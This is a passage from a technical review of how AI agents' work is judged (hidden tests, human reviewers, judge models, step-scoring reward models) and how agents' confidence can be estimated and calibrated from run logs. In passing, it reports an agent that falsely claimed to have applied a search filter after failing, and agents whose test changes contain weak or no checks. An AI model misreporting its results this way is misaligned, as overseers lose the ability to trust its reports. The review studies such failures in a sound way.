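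| Source of the verdict | What it examines | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic test | The final answer, the finished code or the state of a website | Correct work in an unexpected form, and requirements that nobody wrote a test for |
| Person | The output, sometimes with the full trajectory | Details in long trajectories, and effects that need measuring |
| Judge model | The output or the trajectory, as text or screenshots | False claims in the agent's own account, and details of the instructions |
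| Process reward model | The task and the steps so far | Whether this particular agent can finish from there |

### Tests that are too strict or too weak

Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 trajectories of web agents and compared several kinds of verdict with expert labels. Of the trajectories that the rule-based checks passed, 83.8% were successful (precision), but the checks passed only 55.9% of all successful trajectories (recall). For example, one task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The check rejected an agent's full-sentence answer that named the right park because it accepted only the exact text "Acadia National Park".

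Hidden tests for code can reject correct solutions and accept incorrect ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark Kaddour and colleagues used, and estimates that about 30% are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. A separate audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks can't be solved as written.

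Tests that reject correct patches make agents look more overconfident than they are. Suppose that 30% of Kaddour and colleagues' tasks were broken, and that the tests rejected a correct patch on every one of them. The mean forecasts for finished patches would still be too high, at 73% against a true success rate of 65% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 77% against 52% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% against 57% for Claude Opus 4.5. The real effect is almost certainly smaller, since some of the broken tasks have tests that are too weak. By the time of the audit, frontier models passed 80.3% of the tasks, more than the share OpenAI considers sound, so they must have passed some of the broken ones.

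Even a sound test may pass work that the user would reject. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch into the project's main code, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed, even after an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, but others broke other code or failed to solve the problem. The tests rarely failed a valid patch. Maintainers also looked at patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue.

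An agent whose confidence is calibrated to these tests would therefore be overconfident that its work will be accepted. But the models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after the first review.

### How far can we trust people?

The adjustment in METR's study was large because the maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. Reviewers of agents' trajectories are more consistent but still disagree on about one run in nine. A second expert agreed with the first on 89.3% of the WebArena runs that Lù and colleagues checked. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of 931 smartphone runs.

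Evaluators sometimes disagree because they define success differently. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 30 runs that the experts for *AgentRewardBench* had labelled successful, and counted 8 as failures under their own guidelines. Other disagreements arise because an evaluator overlooks a mistake. In the same paper, annotators gave their verdicts and then saw a judge model's reasoning. They changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly all from success to failure. The model had usually pointed out a mistake they had missed, but some annotators may also have deferred to it, so the higher agreement afterwards isn't independent evidence that the model was right.

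People also approve work they haven't measured. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 fixes that coding agents wrote to make software faster and that people merged. Only 18 delivered the speedup, and 9 brought no significant improvement or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the unfixed code. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) found weak or no explicit checks in 80.2% of agents' changes to test files, so passing an agent's own tests gives a reviewer only weak evidence that its work is good.

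### Judge models compared with expert labels

The most precise of the 12 judge models that Lù and colleagues tested, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%, so about three in ten of the runs it passed had failed. Judges often accepted the agent's own account. One agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. Another had to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the basket, and the judge counted this as a purchase.

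Giving a judge more evidence did not always improve its judgements. A judge based on GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% with the final screenshot and 62.1% when it also had a text description of the page's structure. On smartphone tasks, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found that a judge shown 48 screenshots from across the run was 2 to 7 points more accurate than one shown only the last. Success on a phone may be visible only in the middle of a run, for example if the agent saves a setting and then returns to the home screen.

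Rosset and colleagues built a judge called the Universal Verifier to catch false claims. It writes a list of criteria from the task alone, then picks the run's most relevant screenshots for each criterion. The table compares it with two older judges on 140 runs that in-house experts labelled (set A) and 106 that outside annotators labelled (set B).

| Judge and underlying model | Successes passed, A | Failures passed, A | Successes passed, B | Failures passed, B |
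|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 76% | 45% | 88% | 60% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 56% | 10% | 82% | 28% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 67% | 22% | 88% | 40% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 68% | 1% | 69% | 8% |

With a newer model, the WebVoyager judge passed far fewer failures, but on set A it also rejected many more successes. The Universal Verifier almost never passed a failure, but it rejected nearly a third of the successes in both sets. Its overall accuracy implies that about 58% of the runs in set A succeeded and that the verifier passed only about 40%. In set B, just under a fifth of the runs succeeded and the verifier passed about the same share, because its few wrong passes among the many failures offset the successes it rejected. The bias in a judge's reported success rate can therefore change between sets of runs even when its error rates stay nearly the same.

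High agreement can hide the same problem. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) describes a judge that inspects the state of the computer after the run. On 100 tasks, it agreed with people 94 times. It passed 23 of the 29 runs that people counted as successes and rejected all 71 failures. Because most runs failed, two judges guessing independently at these rates would already agree 61% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining agreement a judge achieves:

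$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.94-0.613}{1-0.613}=0.84$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The judge missed a fifth of the successes and reported a success rate of 23% instead of 29%, even though 0.84 conventionally counts as almost perfect agreement. An agent with perfectly calibrated forecasts would therefore appear overconfident by 6 percentage points.

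### Strict and lenient judges

The choice of judge model affects whether the errors are mostly rejected successes or accepted failures. Wang and colleagues tested five judging methods from existing benchmarks and looked at runs that at least four of the five got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge model, 30 of the 48 such runs were successes that the judges rejected. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were failures that the judges accepted. In these failures, the agent had often ignored a condition, such as a request for the nearest car park.

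Combining judges lets a researcher trade one kind of error against the other. With GPT-5-mini and six methods, requiring at least three votes to pass a run gave 90.0% precision and 93.3% recall. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but cut recall to 67.4%. People judged 52.8% of the runs successful, so these figures imply a reported success rate of about 55% with three votes and 37% with five. The stricter rule may be better for selecting good runs to train on, but using it to label outcomes would make most agents look far more overconfident than they are.

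Judges can do much better in an environment they were built for. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), people confirmed 475 of 480 runs that a judge had accepted as full successes, and the other five were partial successes. Performance can also vary within one benchmark. The judge in *Hippo* (2026) matched people on 94.3% of runs overall but only 84.6% of those on a map website. The weakest result comes from agents in real use that handle customers' transactions over several turns. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge model detected only about a fifth of these agents' failure patterns.

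### Telling the reviewer to find bugs

A reviewer's instructions also affect its estimate. Kaddour and colleagues tested standard reviewers of finished patches alongside reviewers told to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before estimating the chance of success. One patch was supposed to make a book-search program return a new identifier, but it failed. The standard reviewer had found the one-line change plausible and given it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer had given it 25% after noticing that a later function would still drop the identifier from the output.

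| Model | ECE, standard → bug-finding | AUROC, standard → bug-finding | Fall in forecast, correct patches | Fall in forecast, wrong patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.58 → 0.55 | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.64 | 8 points | 16 points |

Calibration improved for all three models, but for GPT-5.2-Codex the new instructions only lowered every forecast by about the same amount. Recalibration makes that adjustment better and with less computation. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated to observed probabilities, cut the ECE of GPT-5.2-Codex's standard reviews to 0.01, although a constant forecast of about 35% would achieve the same ECE.

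Gemini and Opus lowered their forecasts more for wrong patches than for correct ones, so searching for bugs may have given them real information. But with only 100 tasks, neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09). The bug-finding reviews also cost more than twice as much ($0.52 each compared with $0.23), and the resulting Brier scores of 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26 were still worse than those from forecasting each model's own success rate for every task.

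### Do models favour their own work?

If models overrate their own patches, a simple remedy would be to have another company's model review them. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks for each pairing.

| Reviewer | Mean forecast for GPT's patches | Mean forecast for Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini | 91% | 72% |

GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. This may be because GPT's patches were better, as GPT succeeded more often over the full set of 100 tasks. GPT's preference for its own patches is statistically significant, but it is therefore not clear evidence of self-preference. Averaged across the two reviewers, the advantage for a reviewer's own work is (23 − 19)/2 = 2 points, which is negligible in a sample of this size. All four mean ratings were also well above the models' usual success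 rates, so changing the reviewer would not have removed the overconfidence.

Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison on smartphone tasks, adjusting for each judge's overall strictness. The Qwen judge marked failed runs by an agent from its own family as successful 8.8 points less often than expected, and the GPT-5-mini judge showed no clear difference. Neither study suggests that self-preference is a major cause of wrong verdicts on agents' work, although each covers only two judges.

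### Models that score each step

Developers train a process reward model to score every intermediate step of a solution. They use the scores mainly to choose among several attempts, for which only the ranking matters. But people often read a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that the solution will end in the right answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested that reading in *Know What You Don't Know*. They stopped written mathematics solutions at various points, had the same language model continue from each point many times, and compared the share of correct endings with the score. They then retrained the last layer of the reward model to predict that share.

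| Problems | Model writing the solutions | Accuracy in one attempt | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.279 | 0.094 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.098 | 0.086 |
| AIME 2024–25 | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| AIME 2024–25 | R1-Qwen-7B | 14.1% | 0.508 | 0.069 |

The original scores were mostly too high, especially for weak models and hard problems, partly because the score depends on the text so far but not on which model will continue it. A good opening might lead to the right answer 80% of the time with a strong model and 20% with a weak one, and one number can't be calibrated for both. Retraining on solutions by the model in question supplies the missing information. The ECE of 0.004 is low partly because that model solves only 0.4% of the problems, so a forecast near zero is nearly always right.

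Scores that are too high waste the chance to try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number of attempts needed for a probability $C$ of at least one success is

$$N=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $C=0.99$, this means 2 attempts at $p=0.9$ and 13 at $p=0.3$. When Park and colleagues used the original scores to set the number of attempts, up to a maximum of 64, Llama-3.2-1B made barely more than one attempt per MATH-500 problem and stayed at 22.8% accuracy. With the recalibrated scores, it made about 41 attempts per problem and reached 46.2%, close to the 47.6% it achieved with all 64. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) also reports that these models overestimate success. Its recalibration method worked well only when the original scores ranked solutions reliably.

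All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a step can't change anything outside the text. For agents that use tools, researchers have mostly tested whether a model can tell good steps from bad ones. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) pairs a correct action with a plausible wrong one, which tests ranking but not calibration. Fan and colleagues found that step labels from DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet agreed with those from human experts on only 67% to 72% of steps. Across 20 models, they also found a bias towards calling steps correct and difficulty in telling errors from harmless exploration. A reward model trained on such labels would probably be too optimistic as well.

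### Which step caused the failure?

After a failed run, a developer usually wants to know where it went wrong. The usual goal is to find the decisive step, which *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines as the earliest critical error that caused the failure. Who&When, a standard test set, contains 184 failed runs, each with one such step marked. In the booking for the wrong San José, the search for SJC is the decisive step by this definition, but someone who wanted to know when to interrupt the agent would mark the payment instead.

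Labelling faulty steps in an agent's run takes expertise and relies on conventions. Annotators for *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) did not count an unsuccessful search as an error the first time, but they counted every repetition of it. They settled unclear cases by discussion. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that a run may contain poor steps other than the one marked decisive, so a method that picks one of those gets no credit for finding a real mistake.

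High scores on these tests can also be misleading. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) found that always choosing the last step as the decisive one, or the first on some benchmarks, is hard to beat. In one set of failed airline-service runs, the decisive step came on average 84% of the way through. In another set, 14 of the 34 failed runs had only one action, so any method would find the decisive step. A method for locating failures should therefore have to beat the better of these two guesses, just as a forecast of success should have to beat one based on step count alone.

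### Correcting a judge's success rate

If we know how often a judge makes each kind of error, we can calculate the true success rate from its verdicts. Suppose 300 of 1,000 runs succeed, and a judge passes 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures. It passes 270 successes and 140 failures, so it reports a success rate of 41%. An agent whose forecasts averaged 41% would seem to have no signed gap, even though it is overconfident by 11 points.

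Let $\theta$ be the true success rate, $a$ the share of successes that the judge passes, $b$ the share of failures that it passes, and $m$ the success rate it reports. Then

$$m=a\theta+b(1-\theta)=b+(a-b)\theta$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta=\frac{m-b}{a-b}=\frac{0.41-0.20}{0.90-0.20}=0.30$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for judge models. People have to label a sample of runs to estimate $a$ and $b$, and errors in those estimates carry over to the corrected rate. If the 20% came from 50 failed runs, its standard error would be nearly 6 points, which alone would add about as much uncertainty to the corrected rate. With a weak judge, $a-b$ is small, so small errors in the inputs can change the result a lot. If $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.4, an error of 1 point in $m$ changes the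 corrected rate by 10 points.

The error rates also have to apply to the runs being judged. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing them for another agent assumes that the judge makes the same errors on that agent's work. If the judge above reported a success rate of 15% for a new agent, the formula would give −7%, a sign that its error rates had changed or that the sample was too small. *Catching One in Five* describes a worse case, in which the judge flagged no failures in a batch of conversations. If the judge never raises a false alarm, the formula gives a failure rate of zero however many failures it misses, and only human labels can show the true rate.

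Correcting the average doesn't correct measures of ranking, such as AUROC. In the example, only 66% of the runs the judge passes are real successes, as are 5% of the runs it rejects. If the judge's errors are unrelated to the agent's forecasts among runs with the same true outcome, a forecast with a true AUROC of 0.80 would have a measured AUROC of only 0.68.

### When the judge believes a confident agent

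To measure calibration, we need the success rate at each level of confidence. We can apply the same correction at every level only if the judge's error rates don't vary between levels. Suppose the agent forecasts a 20% chance of success for half of the 1,000 runs and 40% for the other half, and the actual success rates match. The judge still passes 90% of successes and 20% of failures overall, but it passes 5% of the failures with a low forecast and 40% of those with a high one.

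| Agent's forecast | True successes | Failures that the judge passes | Judge's success rate | Rate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 of 500 | 20 of 400 | 22% | 3% |
| 40% | 200 of 500 | 120 of 300 | 60% | 57% |

The corrected rates still average 30%, so nothing looks wrong overall. But the agent's true ECE is zero, and it is measured as 0.11 with the judge's labels and 0.17 after the correction. The agent also looks much better at telling successes from failures than it is. An overconfident agent that stated 22% and 60% would look perfectly calibrated by the judge's labels. Methods that learn from a judge's labels, such as Holistic Trajectory Calibration, could pick up the same distortion.

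Errors of this kind are likely whenever the judge reads the agent's own account. The judge that accepted a false claim about a search filter would probably have been more doubtful if the agent had expressed doubt. A judge may also miss the same errors the agent misses. The Universal Verifier reduces the risk of being misled by the agent's account by giving screenshots priority over the agent's claims, but no error rates by agent confidence have been published for it or any other judge discussed here.

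The remedy is to have people label a random sample of runs at each confidence level. With separate error rates, the formula gives (0.22 − 0.05)/0.85 = 20% and (0.60 − 0.40)/0.50 = 40%, as it should. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also describes an alternative that doesn't require error rates:

$$\hat\theta=\bar y_{\text{sample}}+\lambda\,(m_{\text{all}}-m_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar y_{\text{sample}}$ is the success rate according to human labels in the sample, $m_{\text{sample}}$ and $m_{\text{all}}$ are the success rates according to the judge in the sample and in all the runs, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the judge. With 100 human labels at each forecast level and a very large number of judge verdicts, the best choice of $\lambda$ would cut the standard error from 4.0 to 2.3 percentage points for runs with a forecast of 20%. For runs with a forecast of 40%,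 where the judge often marks confident failures as successes, the standard error would fall only from 4.9 to 4.2 points.

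## Can the record of a run give a better estimate than the agent's own word?

The record of a run can give a better estimate than the agent's own word if someone has labelled a few hundred runs by the same agent on the same kind of task. Most of the improvement is in the overall level of confidence rather than the ranking of runs. When the tasks change, the ranking often stays accurate, but the overall level usually doesn't.

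An agent's stated confidence is a single number, while the log of its run may contain the probability of every token it wrote, the length of each step and everything the tools returned. Several research groups have built estimators that compute confidence from the log. These differ mainly in which parts of the log they need and whether they produce a probability or only a score.

### Weighting the doubtful steps

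The simplest use of the log is to average the uncertainty of its steps, but this gives a hesitant opening search as much weight as a hesitant payment. An early alternative came from Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, who gave more weight to steps at which the agent seemed to have strayed from the task. Their method has three stages:

1. For each step $i$, take the average negative logarithm of the token probabilities in the agent's written thought and action. This is the step's uncertainty $U_i$, which is high when the model was unsure of its words.
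2. With a separate language model, measure how far the run so far has drifted from the question, and how far the tool's result is from the action that produced it. The sum of these two distances can serve directly as the weight $W_i$. In the preferred version, a hidden Markov model uses the sequence of distances to infer whether the agent is on course, somewhat off course or far off course, and sets the weights accordingly.
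3. Combine the $N$ steps into one figure:

$$U_{\text{agent}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_iU_i)^2}$$

If three steps each have an uncertainty of 0.2 and a weight of 1, the result is 0.2. If the second step has a weight of 3 instead, the result rises to 0.38.

The method needs no extra runs, only a small model to compare texts at every step. But the hidden Markov model needs training runs in which someone has marked how far off course each step was. Zhao and colleagues tested agents built on Llama 3 and GPT-4o on three question sets, and report an AUROC up to 20% higher than that of earlier methods designed for single answers.

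The distances measure whether texts are related, not whether a step is right. In the flight booking, a list of fares to "San Jose" is related to both the user's request and the agent's search, so the weight of that step would probably stay low even though it makes the run fail.

### Sampling the paths not taken

*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) starts from a different problem. A step can look certain only because an earlier decision has already settled it. Suppose the booking agent is equally likely to enter the airport code SJC or SJO, and then always picks the cheapest flight on the list. The choice of flight is certain once the code is entered, but at the start of the run each of the two possible flights has a 50% chance of being chosen.

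Let $x$ be the task, $y_t$ the decision at step $t$ and $y_{<t}$ all earlier decisions. Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty and equals one bit for a fair coin. The uncertainty of a decision then splits into two parts:

$$H(y_t\mid x)=\underbrace{H(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)}_{\text{intrinsic}}+\underbrace{I(y_t;y_{<t}\mid x)}_{\text{inherited}}$$

The second, inherited part is the mutual information between this decision and the earlier ones. For the choice of flight, the intrinsic part is zero and the inherited part is one bit. A method applied to each step separately would miss that bit.

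Computing exactly how much uncertainty a step inherits would mean exploring every path the agent could take, so Duan and colleagues estimate it by sampling. At each step, the model generates ten possible actions, and the program picks one at random and carries it out. This continues until the run ends, and the program does ten complete runs. To estimate the uncertainty a step inherits, it compares the alternatives at earlier steps with the actions taken. The more they differ, the higher the estimate.

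This shortcut assumes that similar decisions lead to similar continuations. If so, the probabilities of the later step cancel out of the formula, leaving only the differences between the earlier alternatives. Duan and colleagues measure those differences by matching strings of text. The method would therefore treat SJC and SJO as almost the same decision because they differ by one letter. It would also rate two differently worded searches as far apart even when they return the same page.

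On a set of Linux tasks, UProp had an average AUROC of 0.771 over five models, compared with 0.748 for the best of seven single-step methods averaged over the same samples. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps to answer, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Leaving out the inherited part lowered the AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4 to 7 points, so that part is informative. However, the comparison omits an obvious alternative that uses complete runs instead of single steps, which is to measure the share of the ten runs that reach the same final answer.

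For a run of 20 steps, the method requires the model to generate 2,000 actions instead of 20 and to complete ten runs instead of one. An agent asked to book one ticket would therefore buy ten, so the method is practical only where actions have no lasting effect.

SAUP and UProp produce uncertainty scores, not probabilities, so a SAUP score of 0.38 doesn't mean a 62% chance of success. Someone has to fit a curve from scores to outcomes on labelled runs before either method's ECE can be calculated.

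### From token probabilities to a forecast

Holistic Trajectory Calibration, the method that *Agentic Confidence Calibration* introduces, builds that fitting into the estimator. It works on finished runs. For every step, it averages the probabilities of the chosen tokens and computes how evenly the confidence is spread over the tokens, how much it varies and how lopsided its distribution is. It then condenses these figures into 48 features of the whole run, in four groups:

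- **Dynamics** (19 features) describe how confidence changes from token to token and from step to step, such as the largest single drop.
- **Position** (14) describes the first and last steps.
- **Stability** (10) describes the average and the variation of the step figures over the run.
- **Structure** (5) covers the number of steps and the number of tokens in them.

Four of the features duplicate others under a second name, which leaves 44 distinct ones. A logistic model turns the features $x_1,\dots,x_{48}$ into a probability:

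$$C=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+\cdots+w_{48}x_{48}+b)}}$$

The weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$ are fitted to runs with known outcomes. With only a few hundred such runs, 48 weights would partly fit noise, so the training adds a penalty on large weights. One version of the penalty, the lasso, sets many weights to exactly zero and keeps an average of 5 to 23 features, depending on the benchmark. On all eight benchmarks, it had a better Brier score than the version that keeps all 48.

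Computing the features takes less than 10 milliseconds for a run of 2,000 tokens, and fitting the logistic model takes under a second. Most of the effort goes into labelling runs. In tests with 100 to 400 labelled runs, the logistic model had lower and steadier errors than neural networks and other more flexible models.

The table compares the lasso version with the agent's stated confidence on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam). The last row is an estimate.

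| | SimpleQA | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.454 | 0.656 |
| ECE, trajectory calibration | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.031 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.655 | 0.593 | 0.614 |
| AUROC, trajectory calibration | 0.752 | 0.706 | 0.644 |
| Brier score, stated confidence | 0.196 | 0.523 | 0.531 |
| Brier score, trajectory calibration | 0.140 | 0.213 | 0.090 |
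| Brier score, constant forecast | about 0.18 | about 0.23 | about 0.09 |

### How much of this comes from the record?

The fall in ECE on Humanity's Last Exam, from 0.656 to 0.031, is the most striking result and the least informative one. The published scores imply that the agent succeeded in only about 10% of these runs. Its average token confidence in the last step had an ECE of 0.686 and a Brier score of 0.561. If that confidence was too high throughout and hardly varied, the Brier score is roughly the squared gap plus $\bar y(1-\bar y)$, where $\bar y$ is the success rate. Then

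$$\bar y(1-\bar y)\approx 0.561-0.686^2=0.090$$

and $\bar y$ is about 0.10. The other token-based scores for this benchmark give nearly the same answer. A forecaster that says 10% every time would therefore have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.09, level with the fitted model. The version with all 48 features scored 0.098, slightly worse than the constant. With an AUROC of 0.644, the fitted model does rank runs a little better than chance, but this adds almost nothing to the accuracy of its probabilities.

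The same calculation is rougher for the other two benchmarks, where confidence varied more with the outcome. The fitted model still beats the constant forecast by about 0.04 on SimpleQA and 0.02 on GPQA, so the log does contain useful information for these benchmarks.

Part of the logistic model's advantage over the agent's stated confidence comes from its training on outcome labels, since the agent's own figures were not corrected. AUROC is a fairer test because recalibration changes it little. It rose by 10 points on SimpleQA, 11 on GPQA and 3 on Humanity's Last Exam.

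*Agentic Confidence Calibration* compares its full method with token confidences corrected by temperature scaling, which fits a single number. On SimpleQA, temperature scaling reached an ECE of 0.071, almost the same as the full method's 0.068. On Humanity's Last Exam, it got no lower than 0.433, probably because it can move a confidence towards or away from 50% but not across it, so it can't turn 80% into 10%. Platt scaling can, because it fits a constant as well as a scaling factor, and it would have been a stronger competitor.

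Pooling the benchmarks makes the estimator look even better. Its AUROC was 0.843 on 3,446 runs pooled from seven benchmarks, but averaged 0.72 within those benchmarks. A pooled score also reflects how well the estimator separates easy benchmarks from hard ones, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found for repair tasks. The five structure features alone, which only count steps and tokens, reached 0.783 on the same pool. Lin and colleagues also found that a step count alone was hard to outperform in their live monitoring experiments.

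The features that mattered varied from task to task, so token probabilities seem to contain no universal warning sign. In 40 fits, five for each benchmark, no feature ranked first more than five times. Two features reached that number, the variation in tokens per step and a measure of how peaked the confidence was in the last step.

Seven of the eight benchmarks consist of questions with reference answers. The agent answers them by writing Python code, which can also call a search engine. Only GAIA, with 165 tasks, requires longer plans with several tools. On GAIA, the fitted model had an ECE of 0.142 and an AUROC of 0.686. None of the benchmarks tests program repair or customer service.

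Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the outcomes, and it agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample. It compared the agent's final answer with the reference answer, so a confident account of the work was less likely to mislead it than it was to mislead the judges of web agents in the previous section. But where only 10% of runs succeed, a 5% error rate means one wrong label for every two successes.

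Access is a further limit. The features require token probabilities, which Anthropic's interface for Claude did not supply when the paper appeared.

### Counting transitions between states

A Markov chain can work from the text alone. It describes a run as a series of moves between a few states, two of which are final: success and failure. Suppose the log of the repair agent shows three other states, and past runs moved between them at these rates:

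| From | To editing | To failing tests | To success | To failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 80% | – | – | 20% |
| Editing | – | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Failing tests | 60% | – | – | 40% |

Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of moves from state $i$ that lead to state $j$, and let $h_i$ be the chance of eventually succeeding from state $i$. Success itself has $h=1$ and failure has $h=0$. For every other state,

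$$h_i=\sum_j P_{ij}\,h_j$$

because the agent first moves somewhere and then succeeds with the chance that belongs to the new state. Here, $h_{\text{edit}}=0.5+0.4\,h_{\text{fail}}$ and $h_{\text{fail}}=0.6\,h_{\text{edit}}$. Solving these two equations gives 66% while editing and 39% after a failed test, and the chance while searching is 0.8 × 66%, or 53%.

Unlike the product of step confidences, this calculation allows for recovery, since a failed test can lead back to an edit and then to success. It also gives a forecast at every point in a live run. Once somebody has labelled the outcomes and written rules that assign each step to a state, the remaining work is negligible.

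A Markov chain's weak point is its assumption that the next move depends only on the current state. Suppose half of the runs with a first failed test are on easy tasks and half are on hard ones. The next edit fixes the problem 70% of the time on easy tasks and 10% of the time on hard tasks, so it works in 40% of runs overall. Most of the runs that fail a second time are on hard tasks, so the success rate of the next edit drops to 25%, and after a third failure it is 16%. A chain with a single state for failing tests uses the same rate after every failure. Separate states for first, second and third failures would fix this, but each state would have fewer runs from which to estimate its success rate.

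If the transition rates in such a model come from counting completed runs, the average forecast at the start of those runs exactly equals their observed success rate, even when the Markov assumption is badly wrong. Every move into a state has a matching move out, so the calculation only reproduces the totals, and the match is not evidence that the model forecasts well. A real test has to use new runs and check the forecasts made later in each run.

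The chain's forecast also can't reflect differences that its states don't record. If "flight search returned results" is one state, a search for San Jose, California (SJC) gets the same forecast as a search for San José, Costa Rica (SJO).

### Reading the layers behind one tool call

At the other extreme of access, *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) introduces model-internal confidence estimators (MICE), which need the model's internal activations. They score a single tool call before the agent carries it out.

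A language model processes text in layers, 32 of them in Llama 3 8B, and normally only the last one produces words. After the model writes a tool call, MICE applies the model's output stage to every earlier layer to get a provisional version of the call from each one. Roughly the first two thirds of the layers produce gibberish, and later ones gradually approach the final text. A separate language model measures how similar each provisional version is to the final call. A classifier uses these 31 similarities and the product of the call's token probabilities to estimate the probability that the call is correct. Subramani and colleagues expected a call that takes shape gradually to be more trustworthy than one that changes abruptly in the last few layers.

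They also proposed a measure of what such a probability is worth. Suppose a correct call earns 1, a wrong call costs $c$, and not calling earns nothing. If the call is correct with probability $p$, making it earns $p-(1-p)c$ on average, so the agent should go ahead only when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

For a web lookup with $c=1/9$, the threshold is 10%. With $c=1$, as in the contracting game of Barkan and colleagues, it is 50%. For deleting files, with $c=9$, it is 90%. **Expected tool-calling utility** is the average payoff per proposed call when the agent follows this rule, with $\hat p_i$ as the estimated probability for call $i$ and $y_i$ as its outcome:

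$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\Bigl\{\hat p_i>\frac{c}{1+c}\Bigr\}\bigl[y_i-c\,(1-y_i)\bigr]$$

The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B on 750 requests to 50 different tools. The calibration error is a variant of ECE that uses a smooth curve instead of bins. MICE's classifier is a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and it was trained on another 1,500 requests.

| Confidence estimate | Calibration error | Utility, $c=1/9$ | Utility, $c=1$ | Utility, $c=9$ |
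|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.184 | 0.351 | 0.015 | −0.323 |
| Token probabilities, recalibrated | 0.041 | 0.356 | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| MICE | 0.040 | 0.356 | 0.100 | 0.024 |
| MICE, tool not seen in training | 0.065 | 0.349 | 0.011 | −0.016 |

Recalibrated token probabilities and MICE have practically the same calibration error, but MICE is more useful when wrong calls are heavily penalized. If the penalty for a wrong call is nine times the reward for a right one, the recalibrated probabilities almost never pass 90%, so the agent makes no calls and gains nothing. MICE's estimates are more spread out, and a few are high enough for the agent to make the call.

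MICE's gains are small in absolute terms. The utility of 0.356 at low risk implies that about 42% of the calls were correct, if the agent made nearly all of them. A perfect estimator would therefore achieve a utility of 0.42 at every level of risk, but MICE achieves only 0.10 and 0.02 at the two higher levels. Its lead at the highest risk was statistically significant for two of the three Llama models tested. The labels may also be too strict, because a call counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

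*Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) describes a successor called ACUTE, which feeds the activations directly into a classifier and so avoids the compute-intensive comparison of texts. On a second set of tool calls, averaged over six models, the version of ACUTE that reads the late layers had a higher calibration error than recalibrated token probabilities (0.07 versus 0.02). ACUTE was still more useful, scoring 0.87 versus 0.78 on a utility scale from 0 (every decision wrong) to 1 (every decision right). On summaries of scientific papers, the two had the same utility.

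Both methods check only whether a call is well formed for the request, which is one of the four judgements around a tool call. They don't detect whether the returned passport fee is out of date. They also require access to the model's weights, which only the developers have for the strongest commercial models.

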